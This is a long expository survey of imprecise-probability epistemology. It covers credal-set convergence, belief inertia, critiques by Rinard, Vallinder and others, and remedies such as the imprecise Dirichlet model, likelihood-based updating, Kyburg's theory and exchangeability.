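Isaac Levi thought inquiry should begin with imprecision and expected it to reduce that imprecision. In *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry*, Levi (1985) considers a group whose members have different probability functions. Before collecting data, the group should keep what its members agree on and suspend judgment about the rest. It does this by adopting the convex hull of their functions, because Levi regards every weighted average of the functions as a potential resolution of the dispute. This position is often very weak, but a stronger one would beg the question against somebody. Levi says that ample data then typically make the group's position more determinate.

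Stewart and Nielsen think the merging theorem supports this picture. A finite group whose members agree on which events have probability zero has a hull with at most one corner per person, so it always meets the theorem's conditions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana add that the group gets the same set whether it forms the hull before or after conditioning. If a group instead averages its opinions into a single function, the result can depend on the order.

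Schervish and Seidenfeld also conclude that agents can converge without conditioning a fixed prior. If the whole updated set shrinks to a point, an agent can adopt a different member's updated probability at each stage and still end up in agreement with everyone else who picks from the set. An agent who switches this way gives up dynamic coherence, the requirement that its successive credences fit together as updates of one prior.

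Stewart and Nielsen extend this point to Jeffrey's rule but doubt that it has much to do with sets. If someone disturbs a single Bayesian's credences by less than 1/n at stage n, the disturbed credences also converge to the truth, and they needn't be dynamically coherent either. An agent who updates in such ways, they add, may be open to a dynamic Dutch book, a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss, though philosophers dispute how much that matters. Stewart and Nielsen's doubt about sets seems right as far as dynamic coherence goes. But the result is useful to an agent that already has a credal set. The differences between the set's members vanish because of the data, not because someone chose to shrink them as with the 1/n disturbances, so in the long run it makes little difference how the agent picks a member to act on.

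### How ignorant can the agent be?

A set of priors with finitely many corners is a good model of an agent torn between a few worked-out views, such as five rival climate models, but a much worse model of an agent with very little idea. Every member of a set with k corners is a weighted average of the k priors at those corners, so the set has at most k−1 dimensions, and even modest vagueness about a coin can need more than that.

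Convergence does not require finitely many corners. If α and β must be whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 100 priors Beta(α,β), their hull has at most 100 corners, and the theorem applies. If α and β can take any value between 1 and 10, the set has infinitely many dimensions, and no set with finitely many corners contains it. This larger set still narrows: its interval for heads on the next toss is 0.09 to 0.91 at first, 0.55 to 0.63 after 60 heads in 100 tosses, and 0.594 to 0.603 after 600 in 1,000. It narrows because the cap on α and β keeps any prior from counting for more than 20 tosses.

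But an agent that sets a cap already holds a substantial opinion. If it has no idea how a coin behaves, it has no obvious reason to admit a prior worth 20 tosses and exclude one worth 21, or 10,000. Using a short list of corners also commits the agent to opinions. If every corner gives some event a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, so does every other member of the set, and the agent starts with a fairly definite view about that event even if it has no evidence.

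The requirement that all members give probability zero to the same events restricts the agent further. Suppose it takes seriously both the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair and the flat prior over biases. It can't use these two as corners of its set, because the flat prior assigns probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.5. It can use mixtures of them, such as one that gives exact fairness a weight of 1% and one that gives it 99%. But its ignorance gives it no reason to choose 1% over 0.1% or 0.000001%, and the smaller the weight, the longer the set can take to narrow.

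## Belief inertia: ignorant credal sets that never learn

If ignorance gives an agent no reason to prefer one minimum weight to another, the agent could decline to set a minimum. At the extreme, this gives the vacuous prior, the credal set that contains every probability function on the events considered. Every event that is neither certain nor impossible then has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Evidence can still settle an event, but the interval for any event it leaves open stays at 0 to 1. This is belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces discussion of it back at least to a 1980 book by Isaac Levi.

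### Complete ignorance

The vacuous prior can't learn because its members respond to the same data in every possible way, including perverse ones. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, gives an example with two tosses of a coin. A probability function assigns ε/2 each to two heads and two tails, and (1−ε)/2 to each of the two mixed results. If ε is 0.02, the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5 at first and falls to 0.02 once the first toss lands heads. Bradley calls such priors anti-inductive, and there are similar ones for longer series. After a thousand heads in a row, the probabilities that members of the vacuous prior assign to heads on the next toss still take every value from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

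The convergence theorems don't cover this set, since its members disagree about which events have probability zero. The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote the first systematic book on imprecise probabilities (1991), didn't think the set's failure to learn was a fault. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says the vacuous model is trivial, which suits complete ignorance because that is itself "a rather trivial state of uncertainty". He adds that nobody should expect such a model to be of much practical use.

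Bradley agrees, and explains why with four propositions, A, B, C and D. If you have no idea what the letters stand for, it's hard to see how rationality could determine how confident you should be in B after learning A. If you then find out that A is "the first toss lands heads" and B is "the second toss lands heads", you can dismiss the anti-inductive priors as unreasonable. Bradley calls the first situation complete ignorance and the second structured ignorance, and thinks we are almost never in the first.

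This is a good defence of the vacuous prior, but it wrongly suggests that inertia is a problem only for agents who know nothing.

### Good learners in a set that doesn't learn

Suppose the agent throws out the anti-inductive priors and keeps only those that learn from a coin in the ordinary way. Bradley describes each of these with two numbers. The first, γ, is the prior's starting probability of heads, somewhere between 0 and 1. The second, λ, is positive and measures how slowly the prior learns. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

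(γλ + h) / (λ + n).

These are the Beta priors again, with α equal to γλ and β equal to (1−γ)λ, so the prior has the same weight as λ tosses. As n grows, the formula approaches h/n whatever γ and λ are, so the probability that each prior gives to heads on the next toss converges to the true chance.

The set of all these priors is a near-ignorance prior. Its probabilities for heads on the next toss span the whole range from 0 to 1, but it constrains other events. For instance, no member gives "one head and one tail in the next two tosses" a probability above 1/2, because a coin with bias x produces that result with probability 2x(1−x), which is never more than 1/2.

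Yet the set is as stuck on the next toss as the vacuous prior. For any fixed h and n, the formula gets closer to γ as λ gets larger, and γ can be anything. Suppose half of the tosses land heads, and consider some priors that all start at 0.875:

| Tosses the prior is worth (λ) | Start | After 500 heads in 1,000 | After 50,000 heads in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.875 | 0.514 | 0.500 |
| 4,000 | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.514 |
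| 400,000 | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.800 |
| 40,000,000 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.874 |

With a hundred times as much data, each prior ends up roughly where the prior one row above it was before. Since the set has no last row, some priors will have hardly moved, however much data comes in. The interval for the next toss therefore runs from 0 to 1 after a thousand tosses and would still do so after a trillion.

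None of this contradicts the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Any two of these priors merge, but they converge at different rates. If exactly half the tosses land heads, the prior worth 4,000 tosses comes within 0.01 of one half after 146,000 tosses, and the prior worth 400,000 takes 14.6 million. No finite number of tosses brings all the priors that close, so merging is not uniform across the set.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 500,000 of a million tosses, and someone offers the agent a ticket for 10 cents that pays 1 dollar if the next toss lands heads. Almost anyone would buy it. But the agent's credal set contains a prior that started at 0.04 with the weight of 45 million tosses. That prior now gives heads a probability of 0.05, which makes the ticket worth only 5 cents, so the agent is not effectively sharp even for this decision.

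### Why excluding extreme starting points doesn't help

An obvious possible cause is the members that start out nearly certain of heads or tails. James Joyce suggested, without endorsing it, that an agent could restore learning by excluding them. Every remaining prior would have to start with a probability of heads strictly between two limits, say 0.1 and 0.9. It would also have to give positive probability to every range of biases, however narrow, so that evidence could move it toward any bias.

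Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. For any number of tosses, any number of heads among them, and any probability strictly between the two limits, some prior that meets both of Joyce's requirements will assign that probability to heads after those tosses.

For example, suppose the limits are 0.1 and 0.9, the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000, and the target probability of heads is 0.80. Beta(3500,500) gives some probability to every range of biases, and it initially gives heads a probability of 3500/4000, or 0.875, which is within the limits. After the tosses, it gives heads a probability of 4000/5000, or 0.80. A target of 0.89 requires a prior with the weight of more than 39,000 tosses, and the set contains many such priors.

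The proof generalizes this. For a given target and data, the updating formula determines α once β is chosen. As β grows, the data matter less, so the prior's starting value must approach the target. Since the target lies strictly between the limits, the starting value does too once β is large enough.

Every value strictly between the limits therefore remains in the interval however much evidence comes in. The interval can even get wider. If all 1,000 tosses land heads, the credences that respond quickly to evidence rise almost to 1 while the slowest stay near 0.1, so an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 widens to about 0.1 to 1.

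Joyce's second requirement doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't specify how much probability each range of biases must get. Beta(3500,500) gives a bias below 0.6 a probability of less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Because that probability is positive, enough tosses of a fair coin will overcome this prior, but other members of the set give the same range far less. Bradley concludes that λ causes the problem, and that removing priors with an extreme γ doesn't address it. A set with a cap on λ does learn, even if γ can take any value between 0 and 1.

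Vallinder's own proposed restriction fails for the same reason. It admits only Beta priors for which neither α nor β is more than m times the other, for some fixed m. This limits the starting value but not λ. With m equal to 9, the starting values run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the set still includes Beta(3500,500).

### Does the agent know too little to learn?

Joyce accepts the inertia in the case of the coin of unknown bias. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," he writes in a passage that Vallinder quotes, because learning requires prior views about how data should alter your beliefs, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has no definite views of that kind.

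This fits the vacuous prior, whose members differ even on whether a head makes another head more likely. It fits the set of Beta priors less well, because they all raise the probability of heads after a head and differ only in how much. So the agent has a definite view about which direction the data should move its credences, but not about how far.

*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) gives an example in which either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one tenth of them are, and the agent has no information about which. On the view Rinard is attacking, the agent's credence that all are green ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Someone now draws a marble at random, and it is green. A green marble has a probability of 1 if all are green and 1/10 otherwise, so the draw multiplies every member's odds in favour of "all green" by ten. A member of the set that started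 at p moves to p/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is higher than p unless p is 0 or 1.

But as p runs from 0 to 1, so does the new value. The interval hasn't changed, even though its members have all moved up. Rinard points out that it would still be the same after four billion green draws with replacement. By then the agent should surely be more confident that all the marbles are green than that nine tenths of them are not green. Using the open interval, which leaves out 0 and 1, makes no difference.

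Joyce's explanation doesn't cover this case, because the agent knows exactly how the data should change the odds and lacks only initial odds. Formally, it is correct that without initial odds the agent can't reach definite final odds. But that is hard to believe in the case of four billion green marbles, and it counts heavily against using the whole interval from 0 to 1 to model what an ignorant person ought to think.

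Rinard also argues against such intervals without appealing to learning. Suppose you are certain that one urn, GREEN, holds only green marbles, and you know nothing about the colours in another, MYSTERY. You should be more confident of drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY. On the usual reading of credal sets, every member must then give green from GREEN a higher probability than green from MYSTERY. No member can therefore give green from MYSTERY a probability of 1, which rules out the closed interval. To rule out the open one, Rinard adds an urn with a million marbles, all but one of them green. You should also be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from MYSTERY, so every member must give green from MYSTERY a probability below 999,999/1,000,000.

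Rinard suggests that the whole interval was attractive partly because people thought that without evidence there can be no constraints. But someone without evidence should be far from certain, and that is itself a constraint. The interval also appealed because the agent can't rule out any chance of drawing green from MYSTERY. But a probability function can take every chance seriously without being extreme. The flat prior over biases does so, and it assigns heads a probability of 0.5.

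Rinard doesn't think there is an exact point where the interval should stop, any more than there is a first shade of red. We can say that the right credence in green from MYSTERY is definitely not below 0.00001 or above 0.99999, and leave open which values in between belong to the interval. This description is accurate but incomplete, and a narrower one might also be accurate.

Even limits this loose would allow learning in the urn with two hypotheses. If no member starts with a credence below 0.00001 in "all green", seven green draws raise the lowest credence to 0.99. By Vallinder's theorem, the same limits on credences about a coin's next toss do not restore learning. The urn's minimum applies to the hypothesis that is actually true, whereas the coin's applies to heads, so a member can satisfy it while giving almost no probability to any bias near the true one. Rinard's argument about confidence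 therefore gives a reason to exclude extreme credences, but whether this restores learning depends on which propositions the limits apply to.

### From one coin to almost everything

A philosopher could put up with inertia about a few peculiar coins and urns. Vallinder argues that anyone who adopts imprecise credences for Joyce's reasons has to put up with it nearly everywhere. The argument starts from what such an agent should believe before it has any evidence:

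1. A rational agent's credal set contains all and only the probability functions that are compatible with its evidence. This was the reason for being imprecise in the first place, since to leave out a compatible function is to act on evidence that one doesn't have.
2. Compatibility is objective. There is a fact about which functions fit a given body of evidence, including an empty one, so there is a single correct credal set to start from.
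3. An empty body of evidence rules out very little. The main constraint is the Principal Principle, by which an agent that knows the chance of an event should adopt that chance as its credence. Similar rules may apply to physical symmetries and to the opinions of experts. All of them concern what to believe given some further information, and none limits how probable that information is to begin with.
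4. Therefore the agent's initial credence in any contingent proposition (one that could be true or false) covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The Principal Principle makes a function's credence in P the average of the chances that P might have, weighted by the probability the function assigns to each chance. If nothing restricts the weights, the average can be anything. One could restrict them by treating some chances as more plausible than others from the outset, but Joyce objected to the principle of indifference because it does this kind of thing without evidence.

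Vallinder then considers how the agent could become less imprecise about P. It could learn that P is true, or learn P's chance. But observed frequencies don't reveal the chance to this agent, as the coin example showed. It might infer the chance of heads from the coin's symmetry, but only if it knew that other things, such as the coin's size or the time of day, make no difference. We think so because of experience and physical theory, but the agent's credence in any physical theory also initially ranges from 0 to 1. Deferring to an expert doesn't help either, because the agent is just as imprecise about whether this person is an expert. And someone who reached a precise opinion by going beyond the evidence wouldn't count as an expert.

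Under what Vallinder calls global belief inertia, the agent's credence in any proposition is maximally imprecise unless its evidence logically entails the proposition or its negation. Vallinder's example is whether a friend who loves spicy food will have an extraordinarily hot curry tonight. Vallinder has eaten that curry with this friend a few times in the past year, and thinks 0.001 would be clearly too low and 0.9 clearly too high, but the agent can't exclude either value. The agent can still make some comparisons, for example that four heads in a row are more likely than five, but it can't make most of the comparisons people ordinarily make.

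One objection is that nobody is ever without evidence, so the initial credal set is a fiction. Vallinder replies that the set represents the agent's standards for interpreting evidence. Since every later set comes from conditioning the initial one, any claim about what the later sets should be like implies something about the first.

The wide intervals in step 4, however, are not enough to establish the conclusion. A set of Beta priors with a cap on λ also starts with an interval from 0 to 1 for the next toss, and it learns. Global inertia also requires the initial set to contain functions that respond to evidence in every way the weak rules of step 3 allow. Vallinder's premises meet this requirement because they admit every function those rules don't exclude. The premise to question is therefore the one about how little an agent can rule out in advance, and an agent can question it without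 giving up its initial ignorance about each particular outcome.

Someone might say that extremely stubborn priors are irrational whatever the evidence, as many Bayesians with sharp credences already think. Vallinder doubts that Joyce could agree, because this would be a constraint that no evidence supports. Vallinder also says that anyone who rules out such priors should show that the priors they do permit avoid widespread inertia.

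Sharp Bayesians face a version of the problem too, because they need a reason to call Beta(3500,500) unreasonable. Vallinder grants this but argues that they are better off. A sharp agent may be permitted to adopt a stubborn prior, but if it does, it will still eventually reach the right credence for the next toss, whereas Joyce's agent must include all the stubborn priors at once and so never reaches it.

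Clinton Castro and Casey Hart use inertia to pose a dilemma for impermissivists, who hold that a body of evidence permits only one attitude to each proposition. Some impermissivists think that this attitude is often an imprecise credence. As Bradley presents the argument, they can't leave out a prior arbitrarily, so they must include every prior consistent with the evidence and the principles of rationality. For the coin, that seems to mean every value of λ, and then they can't learn. If they exclude some values, they must explain why they exclude those and not others.

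Bradley corrects one step of the argument, the claim that a credence covering everything between 0 and 1 must stay that way whatever the evidence, by pointing to capped sets as counterexamples. On the main point, Bradley answers that a cap need not be arbitrary, because it can express how much epistemic risk the agent is willing to take. The lower the cap, the faster the agent can draw conclusions and the more often it will be wrong.

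That is a reasonable way to choose a cap, but it concedes a good deal to Castro and Hart. Two agents with the same evidence but different attitudes to risk will have different credal sets. Bradley accepts this, and thinks a single correct level of caution is too much to ask of rationality. Vallinder reaches a similar conclusion. Any view that avoids inertia has to go beyond the evidence somewhere, and the case for imprecise credences is that they let the agent go less far.

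## Restrictions and updating rules that restore learning

The most direct way to restore learning is to cap how much weight a prior has relative to the data. Peter Walley did this in 1996 with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. A Dirichlet distribution generalizes the Beta distribution from two outcomes to any number. Every prior in the model has the same weight, equal to s observations, but can assign any starting probabilities to the outcomes.

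For a coin, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses then runs from h/(n+s) to (h+s)/(n+s). The lower bound comes from adding s imaginary tails to the real tosses, and the upper bound from adding s imaginary heads. The width is s/(n+s), so it takes s tosses to cut the width from 1 to a half. If s is 2, the interval is 0 to 1 before any tosses and 0.499 to 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Adding priors worth fewer than s tosses would not change the interval, because the priors worth s tosses set both bounds.

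The model also works for the urn of unknown colours. If six draws come out blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and s is 2, the probability that the next marble is red runs from 0.125 to 0.375, however finely the agent divides up the other colours. A flat prior gives 0.25 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 0.12 if they are the eleven basic colour terms.

The cap works if, besides having a value for s, the agent judges that the order of the observations doesn't matter and observes each toss without error. If there is any chance of misreading a toss, the interval stays at 0 to 1, because all the observed heads can be explained as misreadings under a prior on which the coin almost certainly never lands heads.

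### How large should s be?

As s approaches 0, the agent becomes so reckless that a single red marble makes it certain all the marbles are red. If s has no upper limit, inertia returns. Walley suggested a value of s between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009).

Bernard gives two reasons for values like these. First, the set should include the single priors that statisticians have proposed for ignorance, and for a coin the flat prior is worth 2 tosses. Second, the set should agree with classical statistics. Suppose there are eight successes in ten trials, and the hypothesis is that success is no more likely than failure. The p-value ranges from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on when the experimenter planned to stop and whether the test counts results exactly as extreme as the observed one. With s at 1, the probability of the hypothesis has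 the same range. Both reasons are respectable, but they concern how the model relates to other methods rather than anything about the coin.

A small s can also be plainly wrong. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) considers a system with four redundant components. Engineers expect at most 0.5% of failures to disable all four. They then record 36 failures, 35 of a single component and one of two. With s at 2, the upper estimate for four-component failures drops nineteenfold, to about 0.03%. Yet if the true share were 0.5%, there would be an 83% chance of seeing none in 36 failures.

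Troffaes and colleagues conclude that setting s = 2 makes learning too fast when a count is zero, and they let s range from 1 to 10 instead. They set the upper limit of 10 by asking how many single-component failures an analyst would want to see before halving the upper probability of a multi-component failure. With this range, the upper estimate for four components falls only to 0.11%.

A range for s also allows the interval to widen when the data are surprising. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.4 to 0.6 in heads and lets s run from 1 to 10. Five heads in ten tosses narrow the interval to 0.45 to 0.55. Ten heads in ten tosses give 0.70 to 0.96, which is wider than at the start because the data conflict with what the agent expected.

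Bradley defends the cap as an expression of the agent's attitude to epistemic risk, and suggests fixing it in a similar way, by setting a minimum for the lower probability after particular evidence. For example, an agent who requires a lower probability of at least 0.8 for heads after ten heads in ten tosses can't let s exceed 2.5, while one content with 0.5 can let s go up to 10. This makes the cap much easier to think about, but the agent still has to choose the minimum.

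*Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) extends the approach to quantities with no fixed list of categories. The initial ignorance again disappears as data accumulate, and the modeller again has to choose a parameter.

### Banning inert sets outright

Joyce and Vallinder both look for rules about individual priors that would prevent inertia. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, thinks the rule should instead apply to the credal set as a whole. A constraint is pointwise if a credal set satisfies it whenever each member passes some test. Otherwise it is global, like the ability to lift a piano, which a group can have even if none of its members does. Moss proposes the global constraint that a rational agent's credal set must not be inert.

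Moss argues by analogy with sharp credences. Many philosophers accept Regularity, the rule that every possibility should get a positive probability, simply because they think a rational agent should be open-minded. Moss sees no reason why a ban on inert credal sets should need a deeper justification than that.

Bradley makes two criticisms. First, Moss concludes that agents shouldn't have maximally imprecise credences, but the imprecise Dirichlet model starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and still allows learning. Second, for Beta priors, the ban on stubbornness amounts to a maximum for λ, the number of tosses a prior is worth, and each prior can be checked against that maximum separately.

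The first criticism seems right, but the second is only half right. The rule that no prior may be worth more than 100 tosses is pointwise, but the requirement that there be some cap is not. Each Beta prior meets that requirement when taken alone, since it is worth a finite number of tosses, but the set of all Beta priors violates it. So Moss is right that the basic requirement is global, though Bradley is right that an agent can meet it by choosing a pointwise cap.

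The ban doesn't help with that choice, because a set with s at 2 and a set with s at 2 million both satisfy it. It is also weak as Moss defines it. A set counts as inert only if no possible evidence would move it out of the state in question, so a set satisfies the ban if even one possible run of data would do so.

### Discarding priors that predicted badly

Unlike member-by-member conditioning, some updating rules discard priors that predicted the evidence badly. Under the maximum-likelihood rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1993, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions those. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider used a less strict version in 2007, which also keeps priors that did nearly as well, for instance those that gave the evidence at least a tenth of the highest probability.

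This threshold restores learning for the set of all Beta priors, with no cap on λ. Suppose 1,000 tosses produce 500 heads. A prior with mean 0.875 and the weight of 400,000 tosses assigned that result a probability about 10¹⁷⁹ times lower than the best priors did, so the threshold excludes it. The remaining priors give heads on the next toss a probability between 0.466 and 0.534. After 50,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, the range is 0.497 to 0.503. A hundred times as much data narrows the interval by a factor of ten, compared with about a hundred for a capped set.

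However, the threshold does not restore learning from the vacuous prior. Whatever the data, that set contains functions that assigned probability 1 to every observed outcome, and some of these assign probability 1 to heads on the next toss while others assign it 0.

A threshold can also make an agent jump to conclusions. In Rinard's urn, either all the marbles are green or a tenth of them are, and the credence in "all green" initially ranges from 0 to 1. With a threshold of one tenth, the first green draw eliminates no priors and leaves the interval unchanged. The second green draw eliminates the priors that started below 0.09, and the lower probability jumps from 0 to 0.91. With a threshold of one thousandth, the same jump comes at the fourth green draw. Part of the jump comes from using the draws twice, once to eliminate the low priors and again to update the rest.

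The result can also depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the set contains two priors, one that puts all its probability on a coin's bias being 0.9 and one that puts it all on 0.1. After each toss, the agent drops any prior that gave the outcome less than a fifth of the highest probability any remaining prior gave it.

- If the coin lands heads and then tails, the first toss eliminates the 0.1 prior, and the agent ends at 0.9.
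- If it lands tails and then heads, the agent ends at 0.1.
- If the agent judges both tosses together, the priors did equally well, and both stay.

An absolute threshold is worse. If the agent drops every prior that gave the latest toss a probability below 0.2, one head and one tail leave it with no priors. The strict maximum-likelihood rule can also eliminate every prior. When half the tosses land heads, no Beta prior is the best predictor, because among priors that start at 0.5, one that shifts less in response to evidence always predicts better.

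An agent can avoid the dependence on order by always returning to the original set of priors and judging it on all the evidence. It must then remember the priors it has set aside, since later data may bring them back. Bradley mentions Marco Cattaneo's continuous rule of 2014 as another possible answer to inertia. That rule addresses a different weakness, which is that a tiny change in the initial set can cause a large change in the updated one.

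A rule that discards priors can still let some disagreement last forever. Zimper and Ma designed such a rule in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* to model people who keep violating a principle of expected utility theory even after plenty of statistical learning. An experiment published in 2015 had found this behavior.

Their rule keeps a prior if the logarithm of the probability it gave the data is at least k times the best prior's logarithm, where k is a "stubbornness" parameter. These logarithms are negative, so k is at least 1, and a larger k keeps more priors. Suppose the set has one prior for each possible bias, each giving its own bias probability 1. If k is 1.01 and half the tosses land heads, the biases from 0.44 to 0.56 survive however long the series. The range doesn't narrow because the shortfall the rule allows in the logarithm grows in proportion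 to the data, whereas a fixed threshold of one tenth allows the same shortfall after any number of tosses. The rule may describe people correctly, but an agent that wants to learn the bias has no reason to adopt it.

### Weighting the members

An agent could also keep all its priors but take some more seriously than others. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that an agent should give each probability function a degree of reliability and decide using only those that are reliable enough. Brian Hill uses nested sets of probability functions, with larger sets for decisions where more is at stake.

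Suppose s is 2 for the small set and 2,000 for the large one. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent's credence in heads ranges from 0.499 to 0.501 for everyday bets, and from 0.17 to 0.83 when its house is at stake. This is an attractive picture of caution, but it limits inertia without removing it, because an agent using the largest set in the series would still never learn if that set had no cap on s.

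In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) gives each function a degree of membership in the credal set, between 0 and 1. Suppose that in Rinard's urn case, a credence of 0.5 in "all green" has a membership of 1, and membership falls linearly to 0 at credences of 0 and 1. The credences with a membership of at least 0.2 run from 0.1 to 0.9 before any draws, and from 0.991 to 0.9999 after three green draws. Credences near 0 are still in the set, but their membership is now close to 0.

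Rinard objected that any such set must have an arbitrary lowest credence. Lyon replies that the agent's credence is the whole graded set, so it can shift even if its outer limits stay at 0 and 1. This seems a good answer to the objection as stated. But whether the agent can learn now depends on the shape of the membership curve, as it depended on the limits before. If every credence from 0 to 1 has equal membership, which is the obvious choice for a totally ignorant agent, the draws change nothing. Lyon accepts this and concludes that an agent with no evidence about a proposition should have no credence in it. That leaves open which credence the agent should form when it first gets evidence.

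Some evidence suggests that people's uncertainty has more structure than an interval can express. Lyon asked 350 people for a best guess and an interval on each of 30 future events. Giving more weight to the guesses of people with narrower intervals made the group's average about 8% more accurate on a standard score. This supports asking for both a best guess and an interval, but it doesn't settle which weights an ignorant agent should start with.

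Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, use credal sets about credal sets. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that if the higher-order sets contain every possible function, the highest orders converge on one uniform distribution over the original set. They recommend this distribution as a natural prior. If they are right, the agent avoids inertia by becoming precise.

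### Kyburg's alternative to conditioning

Peden, in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, looks for a theory in which evidence alone determines credences, and finds it in Henry Kyburg's work. Kyburg's theory has no priors, so it avoids the problem of priors that evidence fails to change. It bases the probability that something has a property on known frequencies among things of the same kind. When frequencies conflict, it usually uses the one for the narrower class. If 90 to 95% of swans are white but only 1 to 5% of Australian swans are, the probability that an Australian swan is white is 0.01 to 0.05. When one interval lies inside another, the theory uses the more precise interval.

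This last rule overcomes inertia. Someone about to draw from a Tarot deck of unknown composition starts with a credence of 0 to 1 in drawing a Fool. On learning that 90% of the cards are Fools, they move straight to 0.9, because any informative interval takes precedence over the uninformative interval from 0 to 1. An imprecise Bayesian could make the same move only by assuming that the draw is random, and Peden points out that there is no evidence for that. Kyburg's agent doesn't need this assumption, though evidence of a biased draw would override the 0.9.

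The agent isn't told a coin's frequency of heads, so it has to infer it. Kyburg lets the agent provisionally accept any statistical statement whose probability exceeds some level. If that level is 95%, then after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses the agent can accept that the frequency of heads is between 0.469 and 0.531, and this becomes its interval for heads on the next toss.

So agents who follow Kyburg's theory do learn, but they give up conditioning. There may be no conditional probability function that stays within Kyburg's intervals as evidence comes in. An agent therefore can't work out in advance which odds to accept after learning something, and has to recalculate from its total evidence each time. Peden concedes that this makes the intervals unattractive as a guide to ideally rational decisions. He also allows that accuracy-based arguments for conditioning would undermine the theory if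 someone extended them to imprecise beliefs.

The acceptance level is a problem for the claim that evidence alone determines credences. Peden says that context might set the level, or that it might have a fixed value. Either way, two agents who have seen the same tosses but use different levels will have different intervals.

### A speed that the evidence does not set

The table shows the interval for heads on the next toss after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, for three of these repairs, each with a bold and a cautious setting.

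| Repair | Bold setting | Interval | Cautious setting | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on stubbornness | s = 2 | 0.499 to 0.501 | s = 2,000 | 0.167 to 0.833 |
| Likelihood threshold | a tenth of the best | 0.466 to 0.534 | a millionth of the best | 0.417 to 0.583 |
| Kyburg's acceptance level | 95% | 0.469 to 0.531 | 99.9% | 0.448 to 0.552 |

The thousand tosses are the same in every cell, so they can't explain why the intervals differ. Tosses of other coins from the same mint could help fix the setting, because they show how much the coins' biases vary, which indicates how many tosses a prior about the next coin should be worth. But to learn this from the other coins, the agent needs priors about s. If it admits every such prior, it gets stuck on s just as it got stuck on heads. To avoid that, it has to choose which priors about s to exclude.

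When data are plentiful, the choice of s affects only how long the interval takes to narrow. An agent with s = 2 needs about 1,000 tosses to narrow it to a width of 0.002, while an agent with s = 2,000 needs about a million. The choice matters more for events that haven't happened yet. As long as no failure disables all four components, an analyst with s = 10 will give such a failure an upper probability four to five times as high as an analyst with s = 2 will, and a longer record without one will not reduce that ratio.

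## Exchangeability and stationarity: which observations count

A cap on s makes a credal set narrow because every past toss counts as evidence about the next one. This assumes that the tosses are alike in the relevant way. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti formalized this assumption as exchangeability. An agent considers a series of observations exchangeable if the probability it gives to any finite sequence of outcomes depends only on how often each outcome occurs, not on their order. For example, two heads followed by a tail must be as probable as a tail followed by two heads.

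De Finetti proved that an agent who judges an endless series of tosses exchangeable has the same probabilities as someone who thinks the tosses are independent and share one fixed but unknown chance of heads. In symbols, there is a distribution μ over the possible chances x such that any particular sequence with h heads and t tails has the probability

∫ xʰ(1−x)ᵗ dμ(x).

By the law of large numbers, the frequency of heads then converges to a limit that reveals x. *De Finetti meets Ellsberg* (Epstein and Seo 2014) cites the economist David Kreps, who calls de Finetti's theorem "the fundamental theorem of (most) statistics" because it justifies treating a sample as independent draws from one unknown distribution.

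In an endless exchangeable series, a head never makes the next head less likely, but in a finite series it can. Under Bradley's anti-inductive prior for two tosses, the tosses are exchangeable and differ with probability 0.98. This prior can't be extended to three exchangeable tosses. At least two of any three tosses match, and exchangeability makes every pair equally likely to match, so each pair must match with probability at least 1/3, whereas Bradley's prior gives 0.02.

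Exchangeability doesn't have to make the next head more likely after a run of heads. If an agent considers all sequences of a given length equally probable, and not just the reorderings of each one, the tosses are independent for that agent, and earlier tosses teach them nothing about later ones. Rudolf Carnap observed this in a passage that Bradley cites.

### Symmetry of evidence and evidence of symmetry

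De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008) show in *Exchangeable lower previsions* that a credal set is exchangeable only if every member is. They contrast this with permutability, a weaker property. A set is permutable if reordering the observations leaves its lower and upper values unchanged, even though the values given by individual members may change.

Suppose an agent knows that two tosses will produce one head and one tail. One member of its set gives "heads first" a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.1. "Heads first" and "tails first" then have the same interval, 0.1 to 0.9, so the set is permutable. But it isn't exchangeable, because neither member gives the two orders equal probability. The two properties are equivalent for an agent with sharp credences, whose set contains only one probability function.

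de Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, explain the difference with one toss of a coin. You can either win a euro on heads and lose one on tails, or the reverse. If you know that the coin is symmetrical, you are indifferent between the bets. If you know nothing about the coin, which might even have two heads, you are undecided. Adding a cent to one of the bets separates these attitudes, since an indifferent person would now take the sweetened bet while an undecided one might still have no preference.

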